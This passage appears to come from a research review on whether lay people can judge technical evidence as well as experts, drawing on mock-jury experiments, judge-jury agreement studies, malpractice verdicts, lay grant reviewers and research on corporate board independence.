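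Training in research methods seems to help. Kovera cites earlier work in which advanced psychology students were far better than advanced law students at evaluating statistical claims and research methods. Both groups were clever and highly educated, so their training probably explains the difference, although people who choose psychology may also differ from people who choose law. Even trained people judge research partly by whether they like its conclusion. Hans describes an experiment in which law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views.

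*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing about 180 lay people with about 180 people who hold doctorates. Most participants had never served on a jury. They read short criminal cases in which a defence lawyer cited a study on false memories. The researchers varied the number of people in the study, whether it repeated earlier work, and whether its authors had preregistered it, meaning they published their plan before collecting data.

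Lay people and people with doctorates both trusted studies of about 1,000 people more than studies of about 10. On a 100-point scale, the gap was 23 to 27 points for people with doctorates and 10 to 16 points for lay people. Only those with doctorates gave more credit to replications, which repeat an earlier study, and to meta-analyses, which combine many studies. Neither group gave extra credit for preregistration. That may not be a mistake, as the researchers cite evidence that preregistered findings do not necessarily hold up better.

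None of this affected how guilty participants thought the suspect was. Wiechert and colleagues had expected stronger research pointing towards innocence to lower these ratings, but it didn't, even among people with doctorates. Participants may have noticed the quality of the research but failed to use it. Or their ratings may have been reasonable, since a large study showing that suggestive questions can distort memory does not show that such questions distorted this witness's memory.

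*The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports an experiment that found a similar gap. People eligible for jury service rated expert testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently follow their ratings. They also rated one kind of intuition-based testimony above another, though neither had research behind it. An oversight board may likewise recognise good evidence but fail to decide in line with it.

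### Scepticism and discrimination

Courts have long assumed that the other side will expose bad science. In 1993, the US Supreme Court told judges to screen scientific evidence and named cross-examination and opposing evidence as safeguards in case judges admitted unsound evidence. Whether these safeguards work depends on whether the goal is to make jurors more sceptical or better at telling sound science from flawed science. Suppose jurors rate a sound study and a flawed one 7 out of 10 each. If an opposing expert lowers both ratings to 5, the jurors have become more sceptical but no better at telling the studies apart. If the expert lowers only the flawed study's rating, the jurors have become better at distinguishing between them.

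Levett and Kovera found that opposing experts mostly make jurors sceptical. According to Kovera's overview for the Association for Psychological Science, jurors who heard a second expert criticise the first came to doubt both, and their decisions reflected the quality of the research no better than before. A company or litigant with a weak case could therefore hire an expert to attack a sound study, and lay listeners would trust the study less.

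Jones and Kovera found that jurors distinguished better between reliable and unreliable evidence when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them the study's flaws and explain why each one undermined the conclusion. An expert who shows where a study goes wrong is evidently more useful to lay people than one who only disagrees.

Cross-examination helps jurors notice some flaws in research. Austin and Kovera found that jurors recognised a missing control group after a lawyer who understood the science had questioned the expert about it. Similar questioning did not help them notice a test that fails to measure what it is supposed to measure, or one that gives inconsistent results. Cross-examination also requires a lawyer who can find the flaw. When Kovera, Russano and McAuliff showed lawyers the harassment study, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, whatever its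 quality. Few of the questions they planned to ask concerned its design. Like the jurors who heard opposing experts, they were as sceptical of sound research as of flawed research, and they challenged the design of the sound version as often as that of the flawed ones.

Jurors can learn some of the technical knowledge themselves from a tutorial. *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* describes an Australian experiment in which 470 people watched a simulated homicide trial online. In most versions an expert spent about twenty minutes explaining how DNA profiling works and what a match means. People who saw this tutorial later answered 63% of questions about DNA correctly, while those who did not see it answered 42% correctly. They learned much more about laboratory methods than about match probabilities, which the tutorial covered more briefly. Those who found the tutorial easiest to follow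 learned slightly less from it, so asking lay members whether they understood a briefing is a poor way to measure their understanding.

Jurors who knew more about DNA trusted experts less and convicted less often. Among those who had seen the tutorial, 65% of the least knowledgeable third or so voted guilty, compared with 54% of the most knowledgeable. In Delaware, however, jurors who knew more thought guilt was more likely. Jurors who could say nothing correct about mitochondrial DNA put the chance of guilt at 55% on average, compared with 74% for those who made at least two correct statements.

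The difference may come from the evidence. The Australian expert reported a one-in-a-billion match that no rival expert disputed, so people who understood little could easily accept it. The Delaware jurors heard experts argue over a weaker kind of DNA evidence, which people who understood little could easily dismiss. Knowing more may have made people less likely to accept the Australian evidence outright or dismiss the Delaware evidence outright. But the researchers did not assign people to know more or less, so other differences between the jurors could also explain the results.

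The researchers in the Australian experiment could not check whether the tutorial helped people tell strong DNA evidence from weak, because everyone who saw the tutorial also saw the same strong match. Wiechert and colleagues gave every participant a glossary of research terms, made them pass a test on it, and then varied the quality of the evidence. The lay participants still gave no extra credit to replications, so learning what a term means is evidently not enough to make people use it.

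In other experiments, mock jurors who heard an expert use complex language were less likely to spot flaws in the evidence and relied more on the expert's credentials. Hans warns that jurors who find testimony confusing may rely on such superficial cues. Lay members of any oversight body could reduce this risk by insisting on plain explanations, although these can also be wrong.

### Limits of mock trials

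The Delaware experiment is more realistic than most, but its trial and deliberation together took about three hours, whereas a real case of that kind would last two to four days. Short trials could bias the results in either direction. Notes mainly help people remember, so they may be more useful in a long trial than they were in a 70-minute one. Questions could be more or less useful in a long trial, because jurors have more time to think of them but also more time to forget the answers.

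Many experiments are much shorter. In the two described in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, participants took about 14 and 8 minutes on average. People who spend a few minutes reading a summary of an expert's study may miss a confound they would catch after a day of testimony. They may also do better than real jurors, because a written summary puts the important facts next to each other and a questionnaire prompts them to think about the quality of the research.

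Many experiments also leave out deliberation. This may not matter much for verdicts, since *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites research in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds while deliberating, but it matters more for comprehension. In Delaware, the differences between the groups with different aids appeared only after the jurors had deliberated, as did the fall in correct answers on the prosecutor's fallacy.

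Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison. Most of the Delaware juries seemed to take the task seriously, but 23% failed to reach a verdict, compared with about 6% of real juries in large American cities and 2.5% in federal courts. Real jurors may try harder to agree, or to understand, when somebody's freedom depends on it. Only studies of real juries, such as the recordings made in Arizona, can show how they behave.

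Some experiments may have found that mock jurors miss flaws because the samples were small. McAuliff and Duckworth divided 223 people among four versions of the study, about 56 for each, and told half of each group that it had been published. With groups this small, the experiment could easily fail to detect a modest ability to spot confounds. Their result is good evidence that lay people do not reliably notice such flaws, but weaker evidence that they never do.

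Mock jurors, like real ones, have to work with evidence that someone else has chosen. Boards and ethics committees can ask for more evidence, so these experiments probably understate what their lay members could find out.

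## Lay decisions compared with expert decisions on the same cases

Mock trials show what lay people can learn, but their verdicts affect nobody. To study real decisions, researchers have asked judges, doctors and scientists for independent opinions on cases that lay people were also deciding. The lay and expert decisions usually match. When they differ, it is often hard to tell who is right, because experts also disagree with one another.

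### Judges and juries

In the 1950s the legal scholar Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges what verdict they would have given in trials that a jury was deciding. In 3,576 criminal trials, judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. The reported rate for civil trials was the same.

Half a century later, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues made the same comparison in 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, and found 75% agreement (*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, 2005). The table counts half of the deadlocked juries as convicting and half as acquitting, as Kalven and Zeisel did.

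| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Agreement between judges and juries varied widely by location, from 89% of trials in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Different kinds of case go to trial in different places, so lower agreement does not necessarily mean that a city's juries are worse. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, for example, defendants there may turn down plea bargains that defendants elsewhere would accept.

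Much of the 75% or 78% agreement could also be due to chance, because most trials end in conviction. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, excluded deadlocked juries and calculated how often judges and juries would have agreed by chance. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, judges would have convicted about 84% of defendants, and juries convicted about 68%. A judge and a jury who convicted at those rates but picked the defendants at random would agree 62% of the time. The real judges and juries agreed 80% of the time, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. In the later trials they agreed 77% of the time, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

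Some judges in Kalven and Zeisel's study may have known the jury's verdict when they gave their own. Kalven and Zeisel told them to answer before the jury came back but, as Diamond and Salerno point out in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, did not ask whether they had. Some later researchers asked judges whether they had done so.

When judge and jury disagree in a criminal case, the jury is usually the more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). Where judges gave it a 4, they would have convicted about 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. But in the 26 cases where the judge thought the evidence was weak, juries convicted in 12 and judges would have convicted in 7. In the 29 cases where the jurors thought it was weak, juries convicted in 5 and judges would have convicted in 12. So some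 of these disagreements arise because judges and juries read the evidence differently.

Other disagreements between judges and juries are about values. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that juries are freer to act on values the law leaves out when the evidence is close. Farrell and Givelber (2010) re-examine this idea in *Liberation Reconsidered*. Juries also seem to want more proof than judges do before they convict. Deciding how much risk of convicting an innocent person is tolerable is an acceptability judgment, which legal training does not settle. In civil trials, where the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, juries that disagree with the judge side with the plaintiff about as often as with the defendant.

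Kalven and Zeisel found that juries disagreed with judges about equally often in easy and difficult cases. Heuer and Penrod later found no effect of complexity either, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little. If juries went wrong mainly because they could not follow the evidence, they should disagree with judges more often in complex trials. Hans concludes that most disagreements do not come from juries failing to understand the evidence. That is a fair inference, but the findings don't show that juries understood complex evidence, because the judges may have been just as confused.

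This is a serious problem when the evidence is scientific, because few judges have science degrees, and in experiments they have been no better than jurors at screening out flawed studies. Diamond and Salerno add that a jury is more likely than a lone judge to include someone with a relevant background, such as an engineer. In a case about whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects, the appeal judge Alex Kozinski said that the court apparently had to "resolve disputes among respected, well-credentialed scientists about matters squarely within their expertise".

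Judges share some of the jurors' biases. Landsman and Rakos gave judges and jurors a written case about a faulty product, and some versions included prejudicial information. Both groups were more likely to find the company liable if they had seen this information, even when the case stated that it was inadmissible.

### Malpractice verdicts and doctors' opinions

Jury verdicts in malpractice trials can be compared with expert judgments, because doctors can review a patient's treatment and decide whether it was negligent. In *Doctors & Juries* (2007), the law professor Philip Peters reviewed three decades of research on such cases. According to Live Science's *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases*, he drew on seven studies that compared verdicts with the opinions of expert reviewers. In one of them, a New Jersey insurer had asked doctors to rate incoming claims as defensible,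 unclear or indefensible. Day on Torts' *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors* gives the results, shown here as the share of trials that the defending doctors won.

| Reviewers' view of the evidence of negligence | Doctors' wins, all studies | Doctors' wins, New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80–90% | 79% |
| Borderline | about 70% | 70% |
| Strong | about 50% | 58% |

Juries in malpractice cases respond to the quality of care, since doctors win less often as the evidence against them gets stronger. The common fear that sympathetic jurors award money to any injured patient therefore looks mostly wrong. It is more worrying that doctors win about half of the cases that other doctors think they should lose.

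Diamond and Salerno describe a larger study in which medical experts reviewed 1,452 closed claims from insurers across the United States. In 73% of claims, the outcome matched the experts' view of whether there had been a medical error. The mismatches again favored defendants more often than patients. In 16% of claims, the patient got nothing despite an error, and in 10% the patient got money without one. Diamond and Salerno present these mismatches as mistakes by juries, but insurers' closed claims also include those that the two sides settled or dropped, so the figures only partly reflect jury decisions.

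### Why the mismatches favour doctors

Peters thinks the largest part of the gap comes from ordinary differences of opinion among doctors. A second reviewer would have rated some of the cases differently, so a jury that disagrees with one doctor may agree with another. But we might expect these differences alone to produce as many surprising wins for patients as for doctors.

It explains more when combined with another of Peters's points, reported in ABA Journal's *Study: Doctors Win Most Med-Mal Suits*, that cases that go to trial instead of settling tend to be weak. Suppose 100 cases go to trial and the doctor was negligent in only 25 of them. Suppose also that reviewers are right 80% of the time and juries are always right.

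- The reviewers call 35 cases strong, made up of 20 of the 25 negligent ones and 15 of the other 75. Doctors win those 15, or 43% of the "strong" cases.
- The reviewers call the remaining 65 cases weak, and doctors win 60 of them, or 92%.

These made-up numbers come close to the real ones, although the juries in the example never make a mistake. The result depends heavily on how reliable the reviewers are. If they were right 95% of the time, doctors would win only 14% of the strong cases. One way to estimate the reviewers' reliability is to have two doctors review each case separately. If their errors were independent, two reviewers who were each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of cases, and two who were right 95% of the time would agree on about 90%.

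Reviewers may be right less than 95% of the time. Diamond and Salerno cite research by Danzon in which experts were more likely to call care negligent when the patient had suffered a worse injury. Bad results can follow good care, so some of the "strong" cases may have involved a bad result but no negligence. The New Jersey doctors also rated claims as they came in, and more evidence may have emerged before trial. But doctors may be lenient with colleagues, which would make their findings of negligence more believable.

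Peters also thinks that juries give doctors the benefit of the doubt when the evidence conflicts, according to MDedge's *Policy & Practice*. The patient has to show that negligence is more likely than not, so a jury that finds the evidence evenly balanced should side with the doctor. This fits well with doctors winning 70% of the borderline cases instead of half. It explains the strong cases less well, unless jurors see doubt where the reviewers saw little.

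Another of his explanations is that doctors have more resources. *Doctors & Juries* reports that defendants and their experts are better than plaintiffs and their experts at winning verdicts that go against the independent reviewers. If the better-paid expert persuades the jury regardless of who is right, juries are judging credibility badly. According to Diamond and Salerno, jurors tend to ignore or reject testimony they can't follow, and experts persuade them best by teaching well, so hiring a good teacher would help. But doctors could win more of the surprising verdicts for reasons other than their experts. To find out, researchers would have to measure the quality of each side's experts separately and see whether the gap closes when the experts are evenly matched.

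Peters also lists doctors' social standing and a dislike of people who seem to profit from an injury. Diamond and Salerno found in surveys, interviews and recordings that jurors are suspicious of people who sue. But in American state courts in 2005, juries found for the plaintiff in 51% of injury and similar cases overall and in only 23% of malpractice cases. General suspicion of plaintiffs cannot explain this difference, because it extends to other injury cases too. Respect for doctors might explain it, and so might the weakness of the malpractice cases that reach trial.

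Peters concludes that jurors' lack of medical expertise tends to help doctors. He thinks conflicting expert testimony "is more likely to shelter negligent physicians" than to leave jurors free to give patients undeserved money, which is what critics of juries assume it does (quoted in KevinMD's *An against-the-grain study suggesting that health courts actually would be tougher*, 2007). Some reformers want specialised health courts to take over malpractice cases, and Peters suggests these might be harder on doctors than juries are.

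He points out that patients do better before judges than before juries. Judges and juries apply the same burden of proof, so it could not explain the difference if they heard similar cases. But the parties' choices determine whether a judge or a jury decides, so the cases probably differ. Judges are not medical experts either, so their verdicts are a poor guide to what a specialised court would do.

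If Peters is right that jurors side with the doctor when they can't resolve a technical dispute, a lay board's decision in such disputes would depend on who has the burden of proof. When the experts are deadlocked, the board would stop a product if managers had to show that it is safe, but let it through if critics had to show that it is dangerous.

### Lempert's thirteen trials

Lempert looked at thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had already studied closely, including a dispute over contaminated groundwater, an asbestos case, a case about junk bonds and several about competition law. Hans reports that Lempert rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as hard to defend.

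One of the problem verdicts came from an asbestos trial with several plaintiffs. All had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, but some were much sicker than others. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease is progressive, meaning it gets worse over time. The jury took this to mean that everyone would become as ill as the sickest plaintiff, and set the damages accordingly. In fact the disease varies from person to person, but the defence called no witness to explain that.

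In the groundwater trial, the jurors did not understand a question on the verdict form, and the judge's answer when they asked about it confused them further. They guessed wrong about what the question meant, so their answers contradicted each other and the verdict did not stand.

Lempert blames these failures mainly on the lawyers and the judge. That is fair, because the asbestos jurors had no evidence that asbestosis progresses differently in different people, and the groundwater jurors had asked for help with the form. But the asbestos trial also shows that lay jurors lack the knowledge to fill gaps in the evidence. A lung specialist on that jury would have known that the disease varies, even though the defence left this out. A clearer form would have prevented the groundwater mistake without any expert on the jury.

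Lempert's finding that eleven of thirteen verdicts were defensible is encouraging, but it is one scholar's rating of a small number of cases. He counted a verdict as defensible if it was close to what a judge would have decided or seemed fair and reasonable, which is a lower standard than being correct. The cases may also be unusual, since scholars and journalists tend to study difficult or controversial trials. If so, juries may do better in ordinary complex trials than in these.

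### Reviewing research grants

Jurors deliberate without experts, but some medical research funders have lay people and scientists score the same proposals and then discuss them together.

An institute at the University of California, Irvine, that funds small medical studies added community reviewers from outside the university. Treem, Schneider and colleagues (2018) describe the results in *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*. In 2016 the institute received 53 proposals for grants of $25,000 to $30,000. Scientists scored all of them, and community reviewers scored 42. The institute used only the scientists' scores to choose 19 for a second round. Including the community scores would have changed 4 of the 19, but all of the scientists' top 14 would still have advanced.

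Most of the community reviewers had advanced degrees, and some were doctors or nurses who worked outside the university, so many were not lay members in the usual sense. On a five-point scale, they rated their knowledge of the science only about a third of a point lower than the scientists rated theirs. A group with less education might have given quite different scores. Each community score was probably one of four or five for a proposal, so it could not have changed the average much.

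The two groups' written comments differed more than their scores. The scientists commented more often on the scientific approach, the importance of the work and the researchers' qualifications. The community reviewers said little about the scientific and technical parts and mostly discussed how the project was put together and presented. Treem and colleagues think the community reviewers judged what they felt able to judge. Their focus on presentation may be useful, because an unclear proposal can make a good project look bad, but it may also lead them to miss a badly designed study in a well-written proposal.

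Two panels then discussed the same four proposals, which had passed the initial review. One panel had seven scientists, and the other had four scientists and six community reviewers. They started from the same scores and comments but reacted differently. For example, one applicant already had a lot of preliminary data. The scientists' panel thought this would help the project win more money later, while the mixed panel thought the project might be too far along for a starter grant.

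The mixed panel lowered the scores of three of the four proposals, but only its scientists spoke in favor of changing them. It is therefore unclear whether the community reviewers made any difference. Two all-scientist panels might have disagreed just as much. Neither panel ranked any of the four proposals high enough for funding.

In a survey afterwards, the community reviewers rated their satisfaction at an average of 87 out of 100. Giving back and supporting new scientists were among their strongest reasons for taking part, and influencing which topics got funding was among the weakest. People who volunteer mainly to help may be reluctant to challenge a scientist, which is a drawback if their job is oversight.

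Lay reviewers seem to have had more effect at the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds American research comparing treatment options. Its reviewers include patients and others with a stake in the research, such as carers and clinicians, so again not all of them are lay. In *Conceptual and practical foundations of patient engagement in research* (2015), Frank, Forsythe and colleagues explain that scientists must score all five of PCORI's criteria, while the other reviewers have to score only three. Each patient or stakeholder reviewer also gets a mentor who has reviewed for PCORI before.

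In the first funding round, only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the scientists' top 25. That is a much bigger change than at Irvine, but the lay reviewers may not have caused all of it. The final ranking came after a face-to-face discussion, which can also change scientists' minds. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues, 2018) lists no comparison group for the PCORI study. To isolate the lay reviewers' effect, the funder would have needed a second panel, made up only of scientists, to discuss the same proposals.

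During the discussion, the scientists' scores and those of the patients and stakeholders moved closer together, with the patients and stakeholders changing theirs more. They may have learned something about the science that justified the change, or they may have given way to people who sounded more certain. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Asking reviewers privately after the meeting what they thought of each proposal and why would help, because those who had learned something should be able to explain it.

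Agreement with scientists is also an unreliable standard, because scientists often disagree about the same proposal. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, note that agreement between reviewers has historically been quite low. If Irvine had added another scientist instead of a community reviewer, just as many of the 19 proposals might have changed.

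Gallo and colleagues also examined 1,450 reviews of 725 medical proposals and found that reviewers who considered themselves more expert in a topic gave harsher scores. Nearly all of these reviewers worked in or near the field, so the study compares closer experts with more distant ones, not experts with lay people. Boudreau and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment that hid the applicants' names. They attributed it to people noticing more weaknesses in topics they know well. If so, lay members may be too generous to technical proposals because they miss the flaws.

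Closeness to a field can also make reviewers more lenient. In a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, Li found that applicants had a better chance of funding when panel members had cited their work. The reviewers may have known these applicants did good research, or they may have favoured people in their own circle. Lay reviewers are less likely to have such ties, so adding them might reduce favouritism, but it might also make a panel less likely to spot a flawed method.

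### How much agreement can prove

Spencer shows how to estimate the accuracy of juries from how often they agree with judges, even when nobody knows the right verdicts. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials from 2000 and 2001 that ended in a verdict, which gives p = 87%. But p = 13% also solves the equation, which would mean that judge and jury are both usually wrong. Spencer chooses the higher figure, which is surely more plausible, but that choice relies on outside knowledge about courts, not on the agreement rate.

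Even the 87% estimate of jury accuracy is probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so the same misleading testimony can fool both, and every shared mistake counts as agreement. The estimate also assumes that juries are as accurate as judges. If judges were right ten percentage points more often than juries, the estimate for juries would fall to 82%.

Spencer used a more detailed model, which included judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence, to estimate wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately. In one version, juries were right about 83% of the time and judges about 88%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in 290 trials. In that version, juries convicted about 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, while judges would have convicted about 37% of the innocent and acquitted 2% of the guilty.

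On these estimates, judges would have convicted about 25 more guilty people and about 10 more innocent people than the juries did. The numbers are very uncertain, but they show that accuracy alone can't settle who should decide, because someone also has to judge whether the extra correct convictions justify the extra wrongful ones.

High agreement between lay people and experts can support the claim that lay people would be an acceptable substitute for experts, but it is a poor measure of what they add to a group that already has experts. A patient who gave every proposal the same score as the scientists would contribute nothing. Another patient might mark down a study because it requires weekly hospital visits that sick people will not make. That would count as a disagreement, but the patient could be right. To find out, a funder would have to check whether the studies that patients marked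 down struggled to find participants.

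## Statistical studies of company and hospital boards

Thousands of companies publish their accounts and the names of their directors every year, so researchers can compare boards by results instead of by agreement with experts. For companies the result is usually profit or the share price, and for hospitals it is the quality of care. But organisations choose their directors, so a board's make-up may be an effect of the organisation's performance rather than a cause.

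### Why simple comparisons mislead

A board's makeup depends on the directors' choices as well as the company's. *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* reports that after an outside director leaves unexpectedly, companies tend to perform worse and become more likely to restate their earnings and face a lawsuit for fraud. Some directors probably see trouble coming and leave to protect their reputations. The troubled company then has fewer outsiders on its board, even though their leaving may not have caused the trouble.

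Simple correlations between board independence and company performance are also unstable. Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that companies with more independent boards performed worse before 2002 and better afterwards. New laws that year may have made independent directors more useful, but the mix of companies that had them also changed. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, says the older research offers no solid evidence that independent directors add value. Eleven of the fourteen directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, were independent.

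In *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, Atanasov and Black (2016) reviewed a decade of journals and found 863 studies that linked corporate governance to company value or some other outcome. Only a small minority had a convincing way to show cause and effect. Most of these relied on a sudden change from outside, usually a new legal rule. Atanasov and Black counted 75 studies that used such a change.

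### Companies that had to add outsiders

One of the best known studies uses US rules on boards. Stock exchange rules from 1999 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts, to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2003 the two main exchanges also required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the full board. Many companies already complied, but others had to change their boards.

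*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied, between 2000 and 2005. As a hypothetical example, if profits fell from 6% of assets to 5% in the first group and from 6% to 4% in the second, and the groups were otherwise alike, the new directors would account for the difference of one percentage point.

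On average, the added directors made no significant difference. But Duchin and colleagues expected the effect to depend on a company's information cost, or how hard the company is for an outsider to understand. They estimated this from the work of stock analysts, whose job is to understand companies from the outside. They assumed that a company was hard to understand if few analysts followed it, if their earnings forecasts varied widely, or if the average forecast was badly wrong. They ranked every company on each measure and averaged the three rankings.

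Tung gives the results for a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets (Tobin's Q) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

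So outsiders helped at companies that were easy to understand and did harm at those that were hard to understand, as Harris and Raviv's model predicts. Tung suggests that managers of the easily understood companies had kept outsiders off their boards to avoid scrutiny, while many of the other companies had good reason to rely on insiders. Companies already seemed to take this into account, but only slightly. The share of independent directors was 2.7% lower at the companies with the highest information cost than at those with the lowest.

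The study is about outsiders, who may be experts. Duchin and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if directors had financial expertise, worked at a university, or were executives or consultants elsewhere, and found no significant effect. But a finance professor or an executive from another business may know nothing about how the company makes its product, so this test is weak evidence on whether domain expertise matters.

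### Doubts about the natural experiment

The comparison is valid only if the two groups of companies would have fared alike without the new rules. In the imaginary example, if profits at the second group had already been falling faster for years, the one-point gap would not measure the directors' effect. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that the companies affected by the rules had chosen to keep boards without an independent majority while others were moving towards one. The affected companies probably differed in other ways too.

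Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined the study and found that the groups did differ before the rules took effect, with either performance or other important characteristics following different trends. When they compared only companies that had been similar beforehand, noncompliance no longer reliably predicted how much a company's board would change. Without that link, nobody can attribute a later change in profits to the rules. Atanasov and Black found similar problems in other studies that use the same rules.

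This seriously weakens what had looked like the best evidence on outside directors. The period also began in 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom. If many of the companies that had to change and were hard to understand had overpriced shares, their values would have dropped whoever sat on the board. Duchin and colleagues allowed for industry and size, but that might not be enough. Their result still fits a prediction that theorists had made for independent reasons, so it is more believable than a pattern found by chance. But the evidence is only suggestive, and the figures in the table deserve little trust.

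It is also unclear how much the rules changed boards. Some companies reclassified directors, and *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) treats this as partly cosmetic, since a chief executive can find ways to soften a legally required change. Other boards complied, but in a way that may have made it harder for the new directors to talk to the insiders who knew the business. *Death by Committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2016) found that boards increasingly handed work to committees made up only of independent directors. The average Tobin's Q fell by 4.1% after the reforms, although a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show that the committees caused it.

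### Information cost can change

Duchin and colleagues treated the difficulty of getting information about a company as a fixed feature of the company, like its industry. Tung doubts this because managers decide how much to tell analysts. Directors can also see internal documents that analysts can't, so a board may understand a company that stock market investors find hard to understand.

Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, used the 2003 majority rule to test whether companies become easier to understand when outsiders join their boards. They studied the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, using data from 1,849 companies. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do, so part of it measures how much information insiders are keeping to themselves. At a typical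 company that had to add independent directors, their share of the board rose by about 18 percentage points and that part of the gap shrank by about 6%. Managers also published earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the company.

Some of the improvement came before the new directors joined. Managers may have shared more information to attract good candidates, who would not want to join a board that was kept uninformed. The improvement was larger where companies added independent directors than where they only removed insiders. Where managers were well entrenched, for example because they owned a lot of the shares, their forecasts became less precise. This fits the prediction that managers who don't share the outsiders' aims will tell them less.

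These findings rely on the same rules as the original study, so some of the same doubts apply. If the findings are right, outsiders' difficulty in getting information is a reason to demand better reporting as well as a reason to keep them off a board.

### Independent on paper

An independent director may still be an old friend of the chief executive. Hwang and Kim, whose study Tung describes, looked at the boards of the 100 largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They checked for five ties between a director and the chief executive: attending the same university at about the same time, and sharing military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. They called a director with two or more of these ties socially dependent.

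Boards that were independent only in the usual sense paid chief executives about as much as other boards did. When most directors also lacked social ties to the chief executive, pay was $3.3 million lower, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Boards with social ties were less likely to replace the chief executive and cut pay less when the share price fell. The extra pay was associated with lower profits in later years, so Hwang and Kim concluded that these boards were weaker monitors, rather than a benefit to companies that needed advice more than supervision.

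Two of the five ties, academic discipline and industry, are also signs of domain expertise. A chip company that wants an independent director who understands chips will probably look for someone with a degree and career similar to its chief executive's. Lay directors are less likely to have these ties, which is an advantage when they decide whether to dismiss someone.

Independent directors may find it harder to learn what is going on in a company. Cavaco, Crifo and colleagues (2014), in *Independent directors*, studied 1,313 directors at 108 large French companies between 2006 and 2011. Many French directors sit on several boards, and the same person may be independent at one company and have ties to another, so the researchers could separate the effect of independence from that of ability. Independent directors were more able than directors with ties to the company. But once the researchers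 controlled for ability, independence was associated with worse company performance. They think this is because independent directors know too little about the company. The gap was smaller for those with expertise in the company's industry and for those connected to other board members through elite institutions.

Connections seem to help directors get information but also to make them slower to act on it. The effect may depend on who the connections are with. In the French study, these were other board members, whereas Hwang and Kim counted ties to the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

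Sudden deaths offer another way to estimate what individual directors are worth, because companies don't choose when they happen. *Powerful Independent Directors* reports that share prices fell significantly when a well-connected independent director died suddenly, but not when other independent directors did. It suggests that well-connected directors get better information, or that managers take their objections more seriously. Investors may see little value in an outsider who has neither advantage.

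Executives who sit on their own company's board can also be useful monitors. *Are all inside directors the same?* (2011) found that companies performed better when these executives also sat on other companies' boards, particularly when the company was hard for outsiders to monitor. Such executives have a reputation to protect and other job prospects, so they may be more willing to contradict the chief executive.

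### Directors who know the industry

If outsiders struggle because they don't know enough, those who have worked in the industry should do better. Wang, Xie and Zhu, in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, compared independent directors with and without such experience on four tasks:

- Companies did less to manipulate their reported earnings when the audit committee included independent directors with industry experience.
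- Chief executives received less excess pay when more of the directors who set it had industry experience.
- Boards with more of these directors were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance.
- Their companies' shareholders also did better out of acquisitions in other industries.

The last result is surprising, because directors who know their company's industry ought to have the least to offer when the company buys a business in another industry. Perhaps they have a better idea of what the money could have earned if invested in their own industry.

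The first three are mostly process judgments, such as whether the accounts are honest and whether the chief executive has earned the bonus. A lay director can make them in principle, but a manager can blame a bad year on the market, and a director who has run a similar business can better judge whether that is true. Domain expertise therefore seems to help even with tasks that do not look technical.

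The study does not rely on a sudden outside change, so well-run companies may just be better at recruiting experienced directors. It also seems to contradict Hwang and Kim, who counted a shared industry as a tie that makes a director more lenient. Both can be right if knowledge makes directors better monitors and friendship makes them worse. Researchers could test this by comparing directors from the same industry who do and don't have other ties to the chief executive.

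### Did experts make banks safer?

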